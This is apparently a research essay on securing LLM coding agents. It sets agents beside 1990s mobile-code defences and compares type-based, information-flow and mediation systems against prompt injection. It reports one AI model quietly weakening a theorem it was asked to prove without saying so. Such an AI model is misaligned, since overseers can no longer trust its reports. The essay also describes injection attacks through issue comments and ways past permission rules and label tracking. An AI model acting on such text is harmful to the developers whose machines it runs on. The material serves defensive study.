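Safe-Tcl controls the requests that untrusted code can make. *The Safe-Tcl Security Model*, by Levy, Demailly and colleagues, describes a way to run untrusted scripts written in the Tcl scripting language in a "padded cell". Each script runs in a safe interpreter and can't interact directly with the rest of the application. A trusted script in a second interpreter, the master, controls what the safe interpreter makes available to the untrusted script.

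The safe interpreter lacks the commands that open files, make network connections or start other programs. If a script needs one of these services, the master provides an alias. The script calls the alias like any other command, but the call runs trusted code in the master, which can inspect the arguments and refuse the request. In an example from the Tcl manual, the safe interpreter receives made-up tokens in place of folder names, and when it tries to load a file, the master translates the token into the real folder. The script can use the file without learning how the disk is organised.

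A harness that offers a model a few narrow tools is close to a padded cell, because trusted code carries out every call. A coding agent's shell tool removes this protection by executing an arbitrary string of data as a program. Jansen and Karygiannis, explaining safe interpreters, call a command that does this a good candidate for removal.

Many harnesses give the agent a shell and check the text of each command against a list of rules. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, call this brittle. According to a bug report they cite, a fault in Claude Code in March 2026 let chained commands past its permission rules because the check covered only the first command in the chain. A rule against reading a certain file also fails if the agent may start Python, because the rule covers only shell commands and a one-line Python program can open the same file. A padded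 cell would not contain the dangerous command, so the agent could not reach it by rewording its code.

But the test repair needs a shell or something equally general, because the agent has to run the project's tests, which are arbitrary programs. Jansen and Karygiannis warn that it takes skill to build a safe interpreter that is neither too restrictive nor too weak. A cell that couldn't run tests would be useless to the developer.

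### Asking the author for a proof

With proof-carrying code, the program's author does most of the work before the program runs. Whoever supplies the code is called the producer, and whoever runs it is called the consumer. The procedure has four steps.

1. The consumer states a safety policy, such as "write only to addresses that begin with 20".
2. A fixed procedure derives a safety predicate from the machine code. This is a logical formula, and if it is true, the code obeys the policy.
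3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The consumer derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the check succeeds, the code runs without further checks.

Suppose a program fills $n$ bytes of memory, starting at address $b$. Under the policy above, the formula is

$$\forall i \; \big(0 \le i < n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{0x20000000} \le b + i \le \text{0x20FFFFFF}\big)$$

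This isn't guaranteed for arbitrary $b$ and $n$, so no proof exists yet. The producer can add a test at the start of the program that stops it unless $b$ is 0x20000000 and $n$ is at most 0x01000000. The formula then only has to hold for runs that pass. In those runs the last address is at most 0x20000000 + 0x00FFFFFF = 0x20FFFFFF, so the proof is short, and the single test replaces two masking instructions on every write.

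The proof needs no signature. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof fails, unless the altered code is also safe. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard. The consumer has to trust the procedure that derives the formula and the program that checks the proof, but not the producer.

The classic obstacle to proof-carrying code was finding the proofs. Jansen and Karygiannis report early success with memory safety, but the problems they list as standing in the way of practical use include the lack of automated help with proofs, the potentially large size of proofs, and the lack of a standard way to write policies. In 1999, a code producer had little reason to spend weeks on a proof for a consumer who would run the program anyway.

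A language model might do that work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) offers evidence. Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one compiler stage, which rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name, preserves the program's meaning. The theorem states that, for programs that finish, the rewritten program's result matches the original's. The proof is written for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step.

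Human experts spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage. The new proof took about 96 hours, and the model sometimes worked for hours unattended. The new proof is 7,783 lines long, 47% longer than the human proof, partly because the model writes more verbosely.

The experiment depended on human expertise. The model first tried to finish an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines and got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. It succeeded after Paraskevopoulou started again and told it to follow the structure of the experts' proof. She divided the work into phases, chose which case to attempt next and pointed out an error in the model's first version of the main theorem. The 96 hours are elapsed time and nobody logged the human hours, so the comparison with "several months" shows a large saving but not its size.

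For proof-carrying code, this is good evidence that producing a proof now takes much less work where a similar proof exists. It is weaker evidence about the test repair. The compiler stage has an exact mathematical definition and people will use it for years, which justifies days of work on a proof, whereas the model's checking script runs once. Proving that the script writes only to permitted memory would be far easier than proving a compiler correct, but masking also ensures that property and adds a few per cent to the running time.

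### Who states the policy

Paraskevopoulou was most worried by what the model chose to prove. One part of the experts' theorem covers programs that never finish, and their technique for that part did not work for the new stage. The model noticed this and produced a correct counterexample, but it also removed the condition from the theorem and put a trivial value in its place without reporting the change. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker theorem was true. The change was discovered later, during work on a theorem that needed the missing part.

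A proof checker guarantees only the statement that was proved. In proof-carrying code, the consumer derives the formula to be proved from its own policy, so a producer who proves something weaker fails the check. If the model writes the program, the theorem and the proof, that protection is lost, and a person has to read the theorem carefully.

The consumer still needs a policy. One memory-safety policy works for every program, but a policy for the test repair would have to specify which changes count as fixing the test, and the developer has only a failing test and a rough idea of what the code should do. Christodorescu and colleagues raised the need for a new policy with every task, and meeting that need is even harder when the policy has to be a logical formula.

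Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, also think that precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. They propose using a programming language's types as a middle way. A type is a short description of a value or function, such as "takes a number, returns text", that a compiler checks automatically. Whoever sets up the agent writes a small set of types, and the model has to write programs that fit them.

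### Permissions written into types

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, makes the agent write its actions as programs in Scala 3. The compiler checks each program before it runs and sends any errors back to the model. A program can reach files, the network and other programs only through capabilities, which are ordinary values that carry a permission, such as a handle on one folder. Scala can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file, send a message or affect anything else.

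Odersky and colleagues assume that the main model, which runs in the cloud, may be cooperating fully with an attacker. In their design, secrets reach the generated program in a sealed wrapper. The program can apply only pure functions to the contents, and the results stay sealed. It can shorten a confidential contract or compare two of them, but the compiler rejects it if it tries to write the text to an ordinary file. When the program prints a sealed value, the model sees asterisks and the user sees the contents on a separate channel. The agent can also send sealed text to a second, trusted model, whose answer stays sealed.

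The TACIT test used a software project with a folder of secrets. Twelve ordinary tasks were each combined with ten hidden attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. With the secrets sealed, neither model leaked anything in its 131 trials. Without the seal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests, where Sonnet leaked secrets twice and MiniMax eight times.

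Even if the 131 trials were independent, finding no leaks in them would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2%. The compiler's rule is stronger evidence because it applies to every program and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. This matters because the model sees each error message and can try again, which helps an honest model repair its program but also lets a hostile one look for a gap in the checker.

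The restrictions had little effect on performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed programs than when they made ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software issues, a closer match to the test repair, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. But Odersky and colleagues note a limit that matters a lot for software work. Once the program starts an external command, the compiler's guarantee no longer covers what happens, and safety depends on the list of permitted commands. The test suite, which runs the patch, is one such command. For critical uses, they recommend adding a sandbox. They also don't cover timing, so a program could leak a secret bit by taking longer in one case than in another.

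Zhou and colleagues build a similar system, ELBA, in Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows whether it can have outside effects. In their example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers. With a general Python tool, the agent could invent an entry and write it to the file. With a narrow tool that fetches an entry and writes it, the agent couldn't invent anything, but it also couldn't use code to sort the results or pick the earliest paper.

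ELBA lets the agent's program sort entries but not invent them. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called Trusted, and the program can get such a value only by fetching it from DBLP. The program's type permits only the approved operations and pure computation, so a program that calls Haskell's general file-writing function fails the check. If the program starts another agent, that agent has the same limits or stricter ones.

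Zhou and colleagues ran four recent models on office-chat tasks with planted attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. All four resisted all 105 attacks without any policy, so the test couldn't show whether the policy had any effect. They then simulated the worst case: whenever a sub-agent received text that contained an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so it had no other instructions to follow. In effect, this turns the model into a hostile author. They tested each configuration in 735 runs.

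| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. Zhou and colleagues reviewed by hand 29 runs that the automatic scoring had wrongly flagged. The policy also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. It lowers an agent's privileges to those of any source the agent reads, which also blocks legitimate actions taken after it reads untrusted text. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a strict policy like this as a filter, with a person approving only the actions it stops.

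The penalty was much higher than in TACIT's tests, but the two experiments measured different things. TACIT's main test protected only one folder of secrets, while ELBA's policy restricted what an agent could do after reading almost anything. TACIT connects to existing agents as a tool server. ELBA's guarantee covers the whole application, including the code around the model, but developers must write all of it in Haskell.

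A person can learn what a program may do from its type, without reading the code. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that write their own tools. The system, from Amazon, is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. When an agent notices that it keeps repeating a procedure, it can write the procedure as a Lean program whose type lists the permissions the program needs. The harness accepts the program only if the agent already has those permissions. A person issues the first set of permissions, and an agent that creates another agent can pass on only permissions it already has.

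Eisenach and colleagues prove several of these properties about the code that L3M runs and list what each proof leaves out. For example, they prove that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders, but the proof covers the text of the path, so a separate runtime check has to catch links that lead elsewhere. They also prove that the harness creates a permission token only where the agent's grant allows one, but they don't prove that tokens can't be forged, which depends on how they build the software.

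### Checking each effect as it happens

A compiler or proof checker checks code before it runs. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, argue that this is too early when a model keeps rewriting the code and may be hostile. Their example is device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. A model could write a driver tuned to one machine and rewrite it whenever the workload changes. Each rewrite would need a new proof, because a proof covers only one version. A proof also depends on a complete description of the hardware and on trustworthy tools between the proof and the machine code. If any of these is wrong, the proof's guarantee fails without warning, and a disk write that has already happened can't be undone. They accept that software proven correct all the way down to the machine would need no further checks, but doubt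 that this is achievable for native code from a hostile generator.

In their design, the generated driver can't access the device and can only propose commands to a mediator, a fixed, hand-written program that holds a specification of what each request should lead to. Suppose the operating system asks the driver to write a memory buffer to disk blocks 100 to 107. The mediator passes on the request, and the driver finds a free slot in the device's queue and proposes a command. The mediator recomputes the operation, block number, length and buffer from its saved copy of the original request, and the proposal must match on all four. The driver chooses only the queue slot, which the mediator checks is free. If every check passes, the mediator sends the command to the device and records the outcome.

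Suppose the driver proposes to write to block 200. The hardware that limits which memory a device may access allows the command because the buffer is the right one. A monitor that enforces only the device's safety rules also allows it, because block 200 is a legal address on the disk. A test suite that never tried this block would have missed the fault. Only the mediator compares the write with the request, which named block 100, so it rejects the command.

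The idea has a precedent in model-carrying code, a 2003 proposal that Hu and colleagues list among the mechanisms they combine. The producer sends a program together with a model of its security-relevant behaviour, where "model" means a summary of the program's actions, not a language model. The consumer checks the summary against its policy before running the program, and a monitor stops the program if it departs from the summary. The producer doesn't have to supply a proof, and a false summary doesn't help a hostile producer because the program can do only what the summary allows.

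The main difference is who supplies the description. In model-carrying code, it comes with the program, so the consumer has to check a new description for each new program. In Hu and colleagues' design, the consumer supplies the specification, which stays the same when the language model rewrites the driver, so a rewrite can't give the driver more authority.

The proposal includes no implementation, proof or measurements, so nobody knows how much the mediator would slow a real driver or how large it would become. The mediator also enforces only what the specification covers. A hostile driver can still propose nothing or choose the worst of the permitted slots, and the mediator will enforce any mistake in the specification.

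Hu and colleagues give six conditions for the approach to work. Three concern the kind of action. The mediator must be able to tell from a single action which operation it belongs to, see every input on which the right answer depends, and group actions by request even when requests overlap. A disk command meets the first condition because it names its operation, but a file system's raw disk writes do not, because the same write could be part of creating, deleting or corrupting a folder. The other three concern the engineering around the mediator. All effects must pass through it, the list of each action's possible outcomes must be complete, and saving data permanently must be an explicit action that the mediator can check.

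A coding agent's shell commands fail the first of these conditions, since one command can start a program that does anything. A tool that writes a named file might meet it, but the mediator would still need a request to check the file's contents against. The developer asked for a passing test, and no rule can derive the right patch from that request, although one can derive a block number from a disk request.

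### Harm within the permissions

The test repair can go wrong without crossing any boundary. The agent has permission to edit the project, so it can make the failing test pass by weakening the test, or write a patch that gives wrong results in cases no test covers. Memory masking, a padded cell and a proof of memory safety would all let either change through. So would TACIT, and Odersky and colleagues say explicitly that they don't aim to catch wrong results. ELBA's bibliography agent can't invent an entry, but it can fill the file with genuine entries for the wrong papers.

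This limit comes from the task, since isolation controls what code can reach and the code has to reach the project to repair it. Narrower permissions help where the task allows them. A developer who knows the fault is in one file can give the agent write access to that file only and keep the tests out of its reach. But that permission still allows both good and bad patches to the file.

Some of the damage can be undone. L3M keeps a journal of an agent's file edits so that it can restore the earlier contents, and it lets agents make these edits without asking. If L3M can't undo an action and no permission has limited its reach in advance, a second model reviews it. A person reviews it if the two models don't find a safer way to do the same work. This reserves human attention for actions whose mistakes would last. It does little against a plausible but wrong patch, because the developer has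 to notice the mistake before anyone can reverse it.

Once the developer accepts the patch, it also runs outside the sandbox, on other machines where the execution machine's limits don't apply. There it has the authority of the finished product, which may include access to customer data that the agent never had. In 1990s terms, the patch is mobile code again, and it has arrived at a new host with the developer named as its author.

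Eisenach and colleagues guard against a small version of this problem. An agent in L3M may edit a Makefile, a file of build instructions that a later command will execute, but only a person can approve the file for use. The approval applies to the exact bytes the person read, and any later edit cancels it. The safeguard depends on that person correctly judging what the instructions do, which the type checker and the sandbox do not determine.

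## When the content the agent reads is untrusted

In the test repair, the agent reads a public issue page before it installs anything. Suppose the model, the harness and the execution machine are all sound, and the only hostile party is a stranger who left a comment on that page. The agent then runs as its makers intended, but with the stranger's comment in its context. Mobile agents could fail in a similar way, because a host could change the data an agent carried without changing its program.

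### Honest code with corrupted state

Farmer and colleagues worked through two such cases, one of which is the flight search. In it, American's server can raise the stored United fares, and United's server can raise the number of seats to request from American. They expect each airline to be truthful about its own flights because it wants the customer's business, so the danger is that it will tamper with a rival's data.

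Choosing the flight on a neutral host, as they advise, isn't enough if American has already altered United's fares. To prevent this, the agent can encrypt each airline's answer with the customer's public key before moving on. Later hosts can't read the answer or usefully change it, but only the customer's side can decrypt it, so the fares have to be compared there instead of on the neutral host.

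In the other case, an agent runs `ps`, a command that lists running processes, on a suspect machine. That machine swaps the two addresses the agent carries, so the agent spies on its own home machine. Farmer and colleagues took the case from an intrusion-detection system they were designing, in which each part of the network has one protected computer that its agents trust, and an intruder may control any of the other machines.

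This attack is dangerous because of the rights the agent requests at home. The agent needs only ordinary rights on the suspect machine, but at home it has to request more so that it can write its findings into a protected database. The corrupted agent returns to the only place where an honest agent would receive extra rights.

### A web page as a host the agent has visited

An issue page can put a language-model agent in much the same position. The agent fetches the page, and the harness adds its text to the context. From then on, the agent takes every step with the developer's rights, starting from a state that a stranger helped to write. The agent never moved, but that does little to protect the developer's laptop. Like the `ps` agent, it is an honest program that continues at home with data that a hostile party chose.

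The two cases differ in who runs the agent. American's server ran the agent, so it could read everything the agent carried, overwrite any variable, or refuse to send the agent on. A page only supplies text, so the commenter can't see the agent's context, delete the developer's request from it, or change the harness.

Some protections that were impossible for a mobile agent are possible when only the content is untrusted. Farmer and colleagues ruled out carrying a usable key to an untrusted host because "someone will peek". A harness can hold a key while the agent reads a hostile page, and the attacker learns the key only if the agent later sends it somewhere. The harness can also store a record of what the agent has read on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

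In another respect, the commenter has an easier job than the airline. American's server had to find the variable that held United's fare before it could steer the agent. A commenter can write what the agent should do, because any sentence in a model's context may affect its next step.

### Checking the state on arrival

Farmer and colleagues proposed state appraisal as a defence against corrupted state. An appraisal function examines an arriving agent's state and determines which privileges the host should grant. As Jansen and Karygiannis describe it, the agent's author and owner can each supply a function and sign it with the code, so that a hostile host can't change it unnoticed. The function can test invariants, which must always hold, and an agent that violates one may get no privileges. It can also test conditions whose failure only reduces the agent's privileges.

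For the flight search, an invariant might be that the number of seats is two, which would catch United's change to 100 seats. A condition might be that the agent can reserve a fare above $600 but not pay for it. For the `ps` agent, an invariant might be that the stored home address matches the machine the agent left from, which would expose the swap. But if American raises United's fare from $300 to $350, the agent passes every test, because $350 is an ordinary fare.

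Jansen and Karygiannis doubted state appraisal because an agent can have a very large number of possible states, and although tests for obvious attacks are easy to write, subtle attacks are much harder to foresee. They add that the technique's inventors conceded that it may not always be possible to tell a normal result from a deceptive one.

The doubt is stronger when the state is free text, because free text has no variables with known meanings to test. The nearest equivalents of an appraisal function are a classifier that estimates whether a text contains an injection and training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in data.

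Probabilistic defences against hidden instructions have not held up against determined attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers got past a combination of two training methods every time and 12 other probabilistic defences with similar ease. Even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would accept a comment that merely recommends a package.

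### Recording where the agent has been

A path history avoids judging the state, because the receiving host looks only at where the agent has been. Each host's signed entry names itself and the next stop, and the signature also covers the previous entry. For the flight search, the chain would be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_1 &= \text{Sign}_{\text{Home}}(\text{Home}, \text{United}) \\
e_2 &= \text{Sign}_{\text{United}}(\text{United}, \text{American}, e_1) \\
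e_3 &= \text{Sign}_{\text{American}}(\text{American}, \text{Home}, e_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose American wants to hide the agent's visit to United. If it deletes $e_2$, the gap is obvious because $e_1$ lists United as the next stop. If it edits $e_2$, United's signature no longer matches. American can still raise United's fare, but it can't later deny that the agent was on its server. Jansen and Karygiannis consider this a strong deterrent, though checking the chain takes longer with each stop.

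For a language-model agent, the equivalent of a path history is a list of the sources the agent has read. Website comments aren't signed by their writers, and the encrypted connection identifies only the site. But a path history needed signatures because it travelled through the hosts it described. The harness can keep the agent's list itself, so an unsigned record is enough as long as the agent can't edit it.

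The list doesn't show which source influenced a particular step. The model works from the whole context at once, so a cautious harness has to treat each step as influenced by all of it.

### Labels on text

Information-flow control turns this assumption into a rule that a program can enforce. Every piece of data carries a label, anything computed from the data inherits the label, and a policy determines which operations data with a given label may reach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents.

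The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order $T \sqsubseteq U$. The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the more restrictive one, so $T \sqcup U = U$. The context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it, so one untrusted page makes the whole context untrusted. Before each tool call, the harness compares the context's label with the label the tool requires. A tool that changes something important requires T, so the harness refuses the call if the context is U.

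In the test repair, this works as follows.

| Step | Label of the new text | Context afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the repair | T | T | the agent may edit files and install software |
| The agent reads the project's own code | T | T | no change |
| The agent reads the issue page | U | U | the harness refuses further edits and installations |
| The agent tries to install the recommended package | none | U | the harness refuses, or asks the developer |

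The rule keeps a malicious comment from getting the agent to install anything, however persuasive the comment is. It also blocks installs that a helpful comment suggests, and it keeps the agent from writing the patch.

Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label than T or U, which lists everyone who may have written the data. When the agent combines two texts, it also combines their lists. After the agent reads the issue page, the context's label would list the developer and everyone with an account on the site. Such a list resembles a path history without the order of the visits.

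Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. In the test repair, the harness could stop the agent from posting private code in the public issue, because the public isn't on the code's list of readers.

The shell causes trouble here too. In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, the result of calling a tool $f$ has the label

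$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x)$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of its inputs, and $\tau(x)$ is the label of each item $x$ in $R(f)$, the set of everything the tool might read. A shell command might read any file on the execution machine. If one of those files came from a stranger, as most projects' libraries did, the first test run returns untrusted text and the agent is stuck before it has seen the issue page. To avoid this, someone has to declare the libraries trusted or give the agent tools that read less.

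### Fixing the plan before reading

Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. It keeps untrusted text out of the context of the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads that text instead. Its answers go into variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, applies this pattern most strictly. Its planning model writes a Python program for the whole task before the agent reads any outside content. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels of its values and checks each tool call against a policy. In the test repair, the program might fetch the issue page, ask the quarantined model for a patch, apply it, run the tests and repeat up to five times. A comment could not add a step that sends the developer's keys to a stranger.

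FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible than CaMeL, though Christodorescu and colleagues group the two together. Its planning model can choose one call at a time. FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model can ask the quarantined model about the variable or inspect the contents itself. If it inspects them, the context takes the variable's label and the agent loses access to some tools.

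A tool can also set different requirements for different inputs. A messaging tool might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the message. An installation tool would need a trusted package name, so a name taken from the issue page would fail the check.

FIDES may be able to avoid this by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the developer has approved ten packages in advance. The planning model can query the quarantined model for which of the ten the page recommends, and the harness forces the answer to be one of them. The answer then carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, and a policy may accept it as harmless enough. A malicious comment could still cause the quarantined model to choose the worst of the ten. Information also accumulates across answers, so 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish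 about a million cases.

Fixing the plan resembles the 1996 rule that an agent should make its critical decisions on a trusted host. In both cases, the untrusted party supplies data but does not control the decision. The hidden variables resemble the encrypted fares because the agent carries them without opening them where they could do harm.

Farmer and colleagues let the agent decide after it had seen the fares, provided it did so on a trusted machine. A trusted machine isn't enough for a language model, because a hostile comment takes effect when the model reads it, wherever the model runs. CaMeL therefore makes the planning model finish the program before the system reads any untrusted content, much as the travel agency finished its program before the agent left home. The program can still compare two fares and book the cheaper one, because the planning model wrote the comparison without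 seeing either fare.

Preventing untrusted content from changing the agent's steps protects less in a coding task than in a flight search. A malicious comment can still influence the patch that the quarantined model writes, which is the output the developer wanted. The tests then run code that a stranger may have influenced, so the project still needs to isolate it like any other generated code.

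Label tracking can also have gaps. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example from CaMeL in which a program reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. The program's two flags, `tmp` and `rich`, both start as true and public.

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false, and `tmp` becomes secret.
2. If `tmp` is true, the program sets `rich` to false.
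3. If `rich` is true, the program sends an email.

For a wealthy customer, `tmp` is false, so the second step never changes `rich`. The flag stays true and public, so CaMeL allows the email, and anyone who receives it learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that doesn't track labels. A hostile program could use this loop to leak a secret one bit at a time.

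These leaks require a hostile program. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it reads anything from an attacker, so an issue comment alone shouldn't produce a hostile one. The leaks matter more if a stranger can influence the planning model another way, such as through a tool's description. By design, FIDES tracks secrets that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

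### Checking each call against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that untrusted text reaches the planning model, as it does in most agents today. Just before each tool call runs, PACE freezes the call's inputs and looks up where each one came from, which gives a graph of the data's path through the session. It then makes two separate checks.

The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect of the call. If there is one, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut it, which usually means blocking the call. The effect check breaks the call down into its effects, such as "write this file", and compares each with a permission that a fixed procedure derives from the user's request. Text from the model or a web page can't create or widen these permissions. PACE then carries out the decision and records the result for the next call.

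The effect check is a kind of state appraisal that avoids the difficulty of appraising free text. A harness can't list every harmful context, but a program can test a tool call's name and its few inputs.

Li and colleagues prove that PACE separates untrusted sources from harmful effects, as long as its graph includes every path that matters. The graph can miss a path, for example when a secret is paraphrased and PACE's matching rules don't detect it. The full guarantee also doesn't apply to their measured results, because the version they tested, unlike the one in the proof, allows a call that fails the path check if it passes the effect check.

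### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%) with each of two models. Without the checks, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded. With one model, the unchecked version resisted the attack in 138 of the 141 runs where the user's task gave the attack a real chance.

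The banking suite pairs each task with nine attacks, which makes 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance normally defeats it without any labels. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that the labels work well.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when given suitable policies. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

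Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to defences like these. Studies have reported losses of up to 30% of completed tasks, but they compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that acts as if a person had approved everything. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured the share of tasks each agent finished without needing approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked about every important action finished 24.3%, an agent with labels finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them.

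Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on all of AgentDojo. The attack figures for each model come from the group of attacks that worked best against it.

| | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no defence | 48.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | 0.3% | 28.1% | 36.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded, PACE | 0.0% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
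| Tasks completed, no defence | 62.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Tasks completed, CaMeL | 35.1% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Tasks completed, PACE | 59.7% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's attack figures are hard to reconcile with the rerun by Garby and colleagues, in which its policy checks blocked everything. The two studies used different models and attacks, and possibly different policies. The results for FIDES conflict even more on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Li and colleagues found that 24% to 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, more than against an agent with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against Prudentia, which uses the same enforcement, and they say that FIDES gave similar results.

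Labelling may be one reason. Kolluri and colleagues hid the user-written text on each page and left the site's own buttons visible. Labelling a whole page as trusted lets the attack text through, while labelling it all as untrusted stops the agent from clicking on anything. Each group also tested its own system against others' systems, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either set of figures.

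In an experiment on 1,167 cases, Li and colleagues switched the parts of PACE on and off, using the Qwen model. The path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the share of completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and left 64.6% of tasks completed. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls, and no task succeeded with that check alone. Once strangers' text is in the planning model's context, nearly every call traces back to an untrusted source. The permissions derived from the request let useful work continue.

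PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but on the AgentDyn cases in this experiment the full system halved it, from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues also tested an automated attacker that adapted its text to the defence. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, though zero successes in 30 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. These figures don't include the work of writing policies for each benchmark, which the team did before the final runs.

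The quarantined model also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, estimates $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an agent without a defence. The estimate doesn't allow for discounts on repeated input, because the logs didn't record that input separately.

### Instructions the agent needs

The main objection to all this is that a useful agent must take some instructions from what it reads, a point Christodorescu and colleagues make about tool documentation. The developer, for example, sent the agent to the issue page to learn how to fix the test.

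In benchmarks, agents are easier to secure when their tasks don't depend on untrusted content. Prudentia needed no human approvals on WASP and completed more tasks than the undefended agent with almost every model. But those tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent never had to read what other people had written. An AgentDojo task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely is much harder to secure. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planning model sometimes solved it by writing a loop with a branch for every tool. The plan was fixed before the agent read anything, but the file's contents determined which tools it called. Without policy checks, two attacks succeeded this way.

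Someone therefore has to decide which outside instructions the agent may follow. In Prudentia, a person can endorse a piece of untrusted data, and the harness then relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent. If the person endorses the email, the agent can do all ten. Otherwise, the person would have to approve ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

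One endorsement covers more than one approval does, so a mistaken endorsement does more damage. If an attacker has added an eleventh task to the email, a person who skims it endorses that task too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious requests, but acknowledge that people who see many prompts start to approve them without thinking.

Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements into its program before it reads anything. Their agent, Randori, runs in a language that they proved secure with the Lean proof assistant. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but could not do such tasks. The proof doesn't cover data that the program has endorsed, so a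 planning model that endorses too freely can undo the protection.

A task can also come from another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a database. The instruction reaches the planning model of an email agent, which sends private information to the attacker. Writing the plan first protects an agent only if the request is trustworthy, and a request isn't trustworthy if another agent wrote it after reading untrusted text.

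For the test repair, the developer can endorse just the package's name and version, which are easier to judge than the whole page. The quarantined model can extract them, and the harness can show them to the developer and identify the comment they came from. The endorsement then doesn't cover any hidden instruction elsewhere on the page. The request to fix the test doesn't name a package, so a rule derived from the request alone would either forbid every new package or allow whichever one the comment recommends. The endorsement covers only the choice of package. The package's code still comes from a stranger, and the developer may know no more about it than the agent does.

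## When third-party tools and skills are untrusted

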